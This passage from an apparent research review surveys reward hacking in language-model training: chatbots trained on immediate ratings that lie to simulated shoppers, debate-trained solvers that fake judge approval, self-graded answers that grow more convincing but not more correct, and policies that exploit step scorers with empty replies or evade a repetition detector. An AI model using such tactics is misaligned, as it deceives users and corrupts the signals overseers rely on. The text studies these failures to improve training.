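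The critics then repeated one of the two reading experiments using a newer model, full passages, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They counted a result as reward hacking only if accuracy fell, so they concluded that hacking had already disappeared in the version with shortened passages. This is less clear under the wider definition, which also includes cases where accuracy doesn't change.

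*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on a discussion forum, includes a reply from researchers who worked on the original study. They say that shortened inputs are common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also say they left the passage out of the reward model's input on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read it. The critics object that the paper never mentioned this and presented its setup as standard practice.

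The reading results are therefore weak evidence about well-run RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when rewards are assigned without access to the facts. The criticisms weaken the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the study with human evaluators.

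### Ratings that wait for the result

Wen and colleagues could replace approval with correctness because their tasks had answer keys. Advice usually has no answer key, but people often find out later whether it was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator rates a conversation only after seeing its simulated consequences.

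Their main test was an online shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, and the customer had one firm requirement and had to ask the chatbot about it. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that failed the requirement. If the product met it, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three models has it. If the chatbot says that the cheapest one does, and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the customer expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. An honest chatbot says that none of them does, so the customer buys nothing and gets 0. A rating given on the spot therefore favours the lie. After the purchase the lie turns out to be worth −1, so a rating given then favours honesty. Liang and colleagues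 call the customer's expectation the foresight value and the value calculated from simulated results the hindsight value. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the customer believes, but the hindsight value depends on the television's actual resolution.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, an older open model, with a larger model playing both the customer and the simulator of results. Satisfaction and utility in these results both run from −1 to 1:

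| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after a result simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rating after a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that left customers very satisfied but usually sold them the wrong product. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction considerably but made utility positive. In restaurant recommendations and course advice, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback improved utility.

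A study with 200 people then compared two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product was suitable, and buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
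| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost the same at the moment of purchase. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had a slight reason to prefer the chatbot that misled people. Ratings given before the result correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. The study was a small shopping exercise in which participants were assigned requirements, read prewritten chatbot replies and did not spend their own money. Real customers may check claims more carefully.

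### How independent is a simulated result?

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can be wrong without giving the chatbot a reason to lie. If the simulator never reads the conversation, nothing the chatbot says can change what the simulator assumes about the product, even when the chatbot's own model runs the simulation. The customer's decision still depends on the conversation, as it should.

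The protection is incomplete because the evaluator still reads the conversation before giving a rating. The chatbot may also exploit errors in the simulator, even if it cannot influence the simulator's predictions. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that a supplement cures colds. The chatbot cannot make that error worse, but it can learn to recommend the supplement, because customers who follow the advice recover in the simulation. If the chatbot's own model is the simulator, the two probably share many such errors. In the shop, utility was slightly lower when the chatbot's own model was the simulator, at 0.12 against 0.18, but the shop is an easy case because the simulated result can be based on each product's fixed list of features.

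Gupta similarly distinguishes "outcome-verifiable" results, which a fixed program produces and scores (as when a test suite runs a piece of code), from "simulated outcomes", which a learned model predicts or grades. Gupta proves that hindsight ratings rank replies correctly, but the proof assumes that the simulated grades match users' true welfare on average. That assumption is hard to meet for a question such as whether to accept a job offer. Gupta's note relies on mathematical argument and does not test the assumption.

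Hindsight also reveals only the results of what the user did. In one conversation, a customer asked for a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two products had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and got what they had asked for. Under the utility formula, the purchase had a utility of 770 / 950, or 0.81, while the cheaper dishwasher would have had a utility of 1. The customer never learned about the cheaper product, so the rating did not reflect the omission. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the evaluator sees all the results. This aligned ratings with utility more closely, but real customers rarely have that information.

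The same gap would matter in the booking setting, because a user whom the chatbot has talked out of a trip has no failed booking to discover. In the human study, people who bought nothing likewise received no new information before their second rating.

Liang and colleagues prove that ratings approach those of an evaluator who sees the entire future as the simulated period gets longer. If the value of each step varies by at most 1 and each later step counts 10% less than the one before, stopping N steps ahead can misjudge the difference between two replies by up to 0.9^(N+1) / 0.1, which is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A buyer can tell whether a television is suitable as soon as it arrives, but the effects of a gambling habit take much longer to appear. In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, the simulated user gave ratings after acting, but had enjoyed the harmful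 action, and no later harm had appeared yet. The policy learned from this feedback to push people towards harm.

### Drift under sincere praise

In all these cases the policy gains by misleading someone. Training on feedback can also damage a model when the feedback is sincere and there is no score to raise. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found this with a method in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request plus extra text, such as a user's comment, while the student receives only the request. Training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student becomes the teacher for the next round.

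The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the original models refused or answered safely. A simulated user, instructed to accept refusals and not press for compliance, then gave positive comments. Early comments praised the model for its clear refusal. The researchers measured the effect on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe questions. Alibaba's open model Qwen3 14B initially complied with 31% of them. Compliance rose to as much as 55% when the user commented on the model's answers, and as much as 64% when the user's text was a general remark attached to the request. The 55% and 64% figures are peaks, because the researchers reported the stage of training with the highest combined score on two safety tests.

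The praise may not have been the cause, since the irrelevant sentence "I like Owls" also produced large increases in compliance. With the single word "Excellent", compliance reached 97%. Neither text made the original model more compliant when the researchers added it to a request, so the student was not just copying a teacher that the text had already made more compliant. A control instruction not to help did not cause the same increase. The harmful requests did matter, because training on randomly chosen harmless ones did not increase compliance. However, the researchers could select particular harmless requests that did increase it.

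Vetoing bad conversations would have removed little at the start, when the answers were safe and the praise was deserved. The researchers detected the drift because they tested the model on unsafe questions it had not been trained on. Its performance on mathematics and instruction-following did not decline, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drift.

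## The same mathematics problems graded by a judge, a debate and an answer key

Mathematics problems have answer keys, so researchers can keep the key out of training and use it to measure what the policy learned. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a judge's score as the reward. The researchers trained the same policy on the same problems with each of three rewards, to test whether a second model that argues against each solution would stop the policy from fooling the judge.

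### One policy, three rewards

The problems came from a private collection similar to the AIME competition, with half used for training and half held out for validation. Every run began with the same policy, a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model graded a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues chose this arrangement because developers may well use each generation of models to grade the next.

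In the judge-only setup, the judge read the question and the policy's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times per solution, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75.

In a debate, the policy was trained as both the solver and a critic. The critic read the solution and wrote a short argument against it before the judge decided. It earned the part of the reward that the solver did not, which was 0.25 in this example. In each role, the policy could reason privately before writing.

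In the third condition, a program compared the final answer with the key and gave 1 or 0. The other two conditions used the key only to measure accuracy.

### Measuring whether the judge is fooled

Rising reward can mean that the solutions are better or that the judge is easier to fool. To tell which had happened, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key and calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. They counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

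These invented figures for 100 solutions show how it works:

| Final answer | Early: accepted | Early: rejected | Later: accepted | Later: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63 | 7 | 68 | 2 |
| Wrong | 6 | 24 | 21 | 9 |

If a is the number of right answers accepted, b wrong answers accepted, c right answers rejected and d wrong answers rejected, then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

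This gives 0.69 early and 0.40 later. The policy is right 70% of the time in both cases, but its average reward has risen from 0.69 to 0.89 because the judge now accepts most of the wrong answers. A count of correct verdicts would show the problem less clearly, because it falls only from 87 to 77 and a judge that accepted everything would still score 70.

### The peak and what followed

| Reward | Peak validation accuracy | Training runs |
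|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge after a critic's argument | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

The answer key beat the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points before rounding, and debate beat it by 2.11. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered 45% of the gap (2.11 / 4.67). That percentage is less certain than the ranking, because it depends on a single run with the answer key. It would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers put the probability that debate peaks higher than the judge alone at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

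With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while reward kept rising. In debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. This difference matters more than the two-point gap between the peaks, because finding the peak requires an answer key. A developer without one would see reward rise throughout the decline and have no reason to stop training, so they would probably not end up with the model that scored 72.6%.

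Part of the stability may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training would delay hacking under any reward, but it would not obviously raise the peak.

The judge-only policy earned its reward by using authoritative language, taking shortcuts, declaring problems flawed, and writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

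In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile, one at a time, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy's solution always put letter 9 first after lunch, so only the set of letters remaining from 1 to 7 could vary, which gave 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The policy's solution included invented remarks from the critic and the judge approving its logic, and the real judge accepted the solution.

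### Critics that fool the judge

Debate added a critic, which also had a reason to fool the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic's arguments grew long and it won on almost every problem, so right and wrong solutions earned about the same reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

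The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess. All three limits worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to a hacked judge by default unless something restrains the players. They also cite a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

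Instructions influenced the critic less than its reward did. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic whose prompt told it to attack. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When a prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training also overrode that instruction, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak.

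When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the policy hacked it sooner. Adding a critic helped but did not fully make up for the weaker judge. Letting the solver rebut the critique helped further, and brought validation accuracy close to that of an ordinary debate with the standard judge. However, the arguments were often poor. In debates without a rebuttal, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge was easily swayed. Solvers who were given a rebuttal used it to make accusations in capital letters.

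Two other remedies did worse than the judge alone. When the judge chose between two solutions, the policy hacked the judge faster, and when the solver had to write numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. In preliminary tests, debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, which suggests the critic has to keep learning as the solver changes.

### Is a critic an independent check?

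A critic is much less independent than an answer key. It sees only the question and the solution, so it brings no outside information. It has the same weights as the solver, so the two probably share many misconceptions. The policy plays both roles and writes the text that the judge reads, though it cannot change the judge's weights. The critic differs from the solver in its incentive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare it to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers would discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer.

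An argument can still help the judge in mathematics, because the problem statement determines the answer. In one debate, the solver claimed a minimum value for an expression in three positive numbers. The critic replied that the expression could not reach that value, because the solver's equation needed three real solutions at that point and had only one. The judge ruled against the solver. Anyone who can do the algebra can confirm the critic's claim, and checking it is easier than finding the flaw. An argument could not have established the resolution of the television in the simulated shop, because that information was not in the conversation.

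Much therefore depends on whether the judge checks what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without any training, on programming and logic puzzles with known answers. It paired five stronger models with weaker judges from the same families. In three pairings, the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by 7 to 16 points when a critic was added. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, a share that fell by 7 to 10 points. The share of right answers rejected barely changed.

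In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the solution much less often after hearing from a critic, and took the critic's disagreement as evidence instead of verifying it. Because the two conditions were absent in the same pairings, and there were only five pairings in total, the study cannot show which condition matters more.

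The DeepMind team found a similar obstacle. Their critic learned to classify solutions with reasonable accuracy when they rewarded it for matching the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard for the critic to change.

The critic can therefore make the judge's opinion better informed by pointing to evidence. But the judge's verdict still sets the reward, and both players can exploit any errors the judge misses.

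### Judges that see no reference answer

A judge can also gain some independence by solving the problem itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and grade its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The answers had to be short, without extended reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the model could accept by mistake.

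After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%. Only 20% were correct, about the same as before. When the reward was based on an exact match with the answer key instead of the judge's verdict, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate. This suggests that the inflation came from the judge's reward, not the training algorithm.

The wrong answers had also become more convincing to other judges. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate for them rose from 76% to 92%, and a larger Qwen model's rose from 57% to 77%. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the main run. When training used this panel's verdict as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and acceptance of its wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%.

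What did help was making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the policy's:

| How the judge decides | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|
| Reads the answer and assesses it | 91% |
| Is told to recompute the answer while assessing it | 72% |
| Writes its own answer first, with the policy's answer in view | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0% |

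The two middle figures come from a sample of 128 questions and the others from the full set of 1,319. The model could solve 93% of these problems when it worked through them, so it was capable of rejecting the wrong answers. Seeing a finished answer apparently led it to approve that answer instead of working out the problem itself.

Zhou explains the improvement by noting that a judge that solves problems independently and accepts only matching answers will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, about 7% here. When Zhou used these blind solutions as the training reward in a small test, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat, so the reward prevented inflation but did little to improve the policy's mathematics.

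The limit offers less protection when the judge is weak. Kenton's judge solves 67% of its problems, so the same rule would allow it to accept up to a third of wrong answers, or more if they are concentrated on problems the judge also tends to get wrong. It would also reject correct answers to every problem it could not solve, which becomes a serious problem once the policy is better at mathematics than the judge. In Zhou's programming tests, committing to an answer first helped an 8-billion-parameter model but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse.

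The more often a policy is wrong, the more a judge can overrate it. A policy that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by up to 80 percentage points, and the gap in the main experiment reached 74. When Zhou allowed step-by-step reasoning, initial accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, acceptance rose significantly in only three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

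### Agreement and confidence as rewards

Some methods also do without the judge. Majority voting samples several answers to a problem, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards every answer that matches it. Self-certainty rewards the model when its next-word probabilities strongly favour particular words. Both methods assume that a model's frequent or confident answers are usually right.

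*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with an answer key on about 17,000 problems. Early in training, majority voting did as well as the key or better. Later, the policy's answers agreed with one another more and more while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings found, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

In theory, this happens because majority voting reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. If an answer starts with 40% of the samples, more than any other answer, and each round of training doubles its odds, its share grows to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not it is right. In an experiment by He and colleagues that trained a model on single problems with a similar confidence reward, the model's answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of 25 problems. On the other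 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

The five self-derived rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty failed gradually. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra word multiplies that probability by a number below one. Ten words at 90% each have a combined probability of 35%, and fifty have 0.5%. Rewards based on average uncertainty per word led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

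Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found less early benefit. Across several models and subjects, majority voting improved only a model that had already trained heavily on mathematics. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. But a Llama model that had gained nothing from majority voting did improve with it after training on written-out reasoning.

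### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Surprisingly, majority voting works even though its labels are often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step combines the adjustments from a batch of problems, and less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own adjustment. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless other wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

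Random errors do not. Suppose each reward r, either 0 or 1, has a probability e of being flipped. Its average value is then

(1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)r

Subtracting the group average during training removes the constant e and leaves the correct adjustment multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 30% of rewards flipped (e = 0.3), the model still moves in the right direction on average, but at 40% of the speed.

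Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same answers with different rewards and comparing the direction of each resulting update with the direction of the update produced by the answer key. In the last column, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative number means training would move away from the answer key's direction. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

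| Reward | Rewards that differ from the key | Agreement with the key's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Key with random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Key with errors that favour short answers | 20% | 0.29 |
| Key with errors that favour short answers | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |

At a 20% error rate, random mistakes were harmless, while consistent ones removed most of the useful signal. The majority vote's mistakes were specific to each problem, so they cancelled almost completely. The learned reward model deviated only slightly, but a larger batch cannot correct this because the same preference affects every problem. Rahman and colleagues found similar tolerance of errors in full training runs. They replaced the key's answers with the model's own most common wrong answers, and in most settings performance stayed close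 to normal with up to 30% of the labels wrong.

These measurements describe individual updates, and small differences can build up over a run. After 20 steps, training with the answer key raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on held-out problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with majority voting raised it only to 77.2%. Wilson and colleagues also found that the vote's errors leaned slightly in the same direction from one step to the next and accumulated a little faster than random errors would.

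Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes how such a common direction could grow. Suppose a model slightly prefers a certain number as an answer. On problems where it is undecided, the preference tips some votes towards that number. Training then rewards the number, which strengthens the preference and tips more votes. The process stops when the model is confident in its answer to each problem. In Ding's mathematical model, where each problem has two possible answers and three votes, this happens once the favoured answer's probability passes 79%.

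More training problems give the preference more time to spread. With N problems, each one receives only 1/N of the training that would make the model confident about it, but the shared preference receives a push from all of them. The number of problems at which the model collapses is roughly

ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the initial size of the shared preference, λ is how strongly it affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Halving λ makes about four times as many problems safe.

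This would explain a puzzling result from He and colleagues. Over 600 steps, majority voting was stable with 128 problems or fewer but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding tested the theory in simulation and in a small language model. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. But the formula underestimated how often the network would collapse.

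In the DeepMind study, the answer key produced a much larger gap between training and validation reward than the judge did, with or without a critic, and that gap grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's gap was smaller because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick that works on the training problems would then work on new ones too, so a policy could earn high validation reward from the same judge without having learned more mathematics.

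## Scores for reasoning steps in mathematics and code, tied to verified results

The answer key was the best of Google DeepMind's three rewards, but it gives no guidance on a hard problem when every attempt fails. A process reward model scores each step, so it can still separate promising failures from hopeless ones, but a policy can learn to get high scores without solving any problems. Designers who want the extra guidance have therefore tied the step scores to verified results, in quite different ways.

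### When an outcome check gives no signal

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group gives no signal is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 16.8% |
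| 5% | 66.3% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% |

Increasing the number of attempts helps only slowly. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 64 attempts takes eight times as much compute as a group of eight and still gives no signal 53% of the time.

In *VeriGate* (2026), Agrawal, Liu and Huang found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, and on 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One pass of training with an answer check reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A model with 7 billion parameters did little better, starting at 41.7% and 79.2%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO throughout training and found that a larger share of unsolved problems went with worse relative test performance (a correlation of −0.86).

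A group of attempts at an easy problem also gives no signal if every attempt succeeds. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of groups without a signal rose from about 40% to 69% as a 7-billion-parameter model improved. Even when the check gives a signal, it is coarse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that good steps in a partly successful solution get no credit.

### What a process reward model can miss

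Developers usually build a process reward model by training a language model on solutions whose steps people or programs have marked as right or wrong. Given a question and the solution so far, the model scores the latest step. Developers mostly test it on finished solutions, for instance by checking whether it can find the first error. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that such tests do not directly show how the model behaves when text is optimized to score well on it.

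Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran that kind of test on two families of open models. Skywork's models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first mistake, so they used the lowest score of any step.

They first edited finished solutions. Rewording the solutions barely changed either model's scores, which is the desired result. But inserting a made-up assumption into the reasoning lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and deleting the question lowered the Qwen scorer's score by only 0.07.

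The next experiment was a search for strings of text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. A string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on new problems. The same search failed against the Qwen scorer, whose scores went down.

Finally, they trained a small policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only the step scores as reward. With the smaller Skywork model, reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To see how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest can hardly have come from sound mathematics, because accuracy was so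 low.

The Qwen scorer had withstood the search for strings, but it did worse in training. Reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so the scorer had no error to penalize. The earlier search could only add text to a solution, whereas in training the policy could also learn to leave the solution out.

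The low accuracy is partly due to the task, since a policy of this size solves very few AIME problems. The runs show that the scores were easy to exploit, but the researchers did not train a comparison model with an answer key, so it is unclear how much the same policy would have learned from one.

### Adding up the scores or taking the worst

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of this hacking on the way training turns scores into credit. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their method, called PURE, uses the worst score instead. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

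min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The steps up to and including the worst one share the blame for it, and the later ones get neither credit nor blame. These invented scores for a failed solution show the difference:

| Step | Score | Credit, summed | Credit, worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline an approach | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Refine the outline | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Set up an equation | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
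| Solve it, wrongly | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| State the answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores encourages a policy to write an outline rather than try to solve the problem. A policy that writes ten outline steps at 0.9 each and then stops would score 9. Under the worst-step rule, extra steps can never raise the score, so there is no benefit to padding the outline. The policy still scores higher by stopping after the outline, because its worst step then scores 0.9 instead of −0.8.

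PURE approximates the worst score by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). At T = 0.1, the value the researchers used, the wrong step in the example gets about 99% of the weight.

They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. One version used only step scores and another used only the answer key. The third used step scores on every problem and added the answer key on a random tenth of them. The average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

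| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Answer key only | Step scores and 10% answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

All these runs used the worst-step rule. With summed credit, training collapsed by step 25, even when the answer key covered a tenth of the problems.

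Every run on step scores alone ended in reward hacking. For one of the mathematics models, this began at step 270, when the score kept rising and correctness dropped sharply. In the table, which gives the best version saved during each run, step scores alone did as well as the answer key and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. But a developer needs answer keys to know which version is best. The step scores also contained outside information, since Cheng and colleagues had trained the scorer on a large set of solutions that people had marked step by step.

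On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward's five-point lead over the answer key comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23. The model trained with the combined reward answered 33 of the 40 questions correctly, while the model trained on the answer key answered 24. Without AMC23, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points. The other two models are better evidence for combining the rewards, because their leads stay above three points without that benchmark.

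### Three ways to avoid solving the problem

The paper describes three kinds of hacking. One, called "only thinking, not solving", came from summed credit. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, the policy wrote seven tidy steps about which identities to use but never substituted any numbers.

In another kind, the policy wrote its whole answer as a single step. The scorer treats a blank line as the end of a step. Training subtracts an average from each score, and one way of calculating that average penalized solutions with more steps, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. The scorer could then no longer judge the steps separately. In one example, the policy worked through a whole geometry problem in one block and arrived at √545, although the correct answer is 30.

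The most common kind had no steps. The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, regardless of whether anything follows, so it gave these replies high marks. Long training on step scores alone always ended this way. Essentially the same thing happened to Tiwari and colleagues with the Qwen scorer, where the lowest step score was also the reward.

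An answer key catches all of these empty replies, because none of them contains the right answer. A key for a tenth of the problems was probably enough because "Thank you." exploits the scoring in the same way on every problem, and the policy cannot distinguish problems that have a key from those that don't. A penalty on 800 problems therefore discourages the reply on the other 7,200. A key for so few problems might miss an exploit that worked only on particular kinds of problem.

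The combined reward also failed in a run with the step scores doubled. Training was stable for 360 steps, then some very long and repetitive answers passed the answer check, and reward and accuracy collapsed within five updates. The check rewards a match with the answer key and ignores the quality of the surrounding text. When the researchers gave zero reward to answers flagged by a repetition detector, the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the detector could not recognize. The policy in the block-moving simulation had likewise learned to evade the tampering detector once the detector affected its reward.

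### Step scores only when every attempt fails

PURE applies step scores to every problem. VeriGate uses them only where the answer check gives no guidance on a hard problem:

| Attempts in the group | What determines the update |
|---|---|
| Some pass and some fail | The answer check |
| All fail | The step scores |
| All pass | Nothing |

VeriGate uses step scores only as a fallback. If any attempt at a problem succeeds, the step scores don't count for that group of attempts.

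When every attempt fails, VeriGate gives each step a total c, the sum of its own score and all later scores in the same attempt. The step's advantage is then

(c − average of c in the group) / standard deviation of c in the group

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every total in the group, or multiplying every total by the same positive factor, does not change this advantage. A stock phrase that raised all the totals equally would therefore not increase any attempt's advantage. But the proof does not cover a habit that appears in only some of the attempts, as a new exploit does at first.

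Subtracting the average does not remove the reward for padding. Suppose one failed attempt has three steps that each score 0.9, and another has six steps that each score 0.6. Each step's total is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The totals are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 for the short attempt, and fall from 3.6 to 0.6 for the long one. The average total across all nine steps is 2.0, so the first step has an advantage of 1.6 in the long attempt and 0.7 in the short one. Training favours the longer attempt, although the scorer rated each of its steps lower.

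With summed credit of this kind, PURE collapsed almost at once. VeriGate avoided that, and the fallback rule seems to be the main reason. These are average accuracies on six benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| One step-based score per solution, always | 10.0% |
| One step-based score per solution, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
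| VeriGate's credit for each step, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's credit for each step, only when all attempts fail | 27.8% |

Each solution's score was the product of its step scores. The fallback rule raised accuracy by 16.7 points with this crude score and by 6.1 points with VeriGate's more elaborate credit. With the rule in place, VeriGate's credit improved accuracy by only about one point over the crude score.

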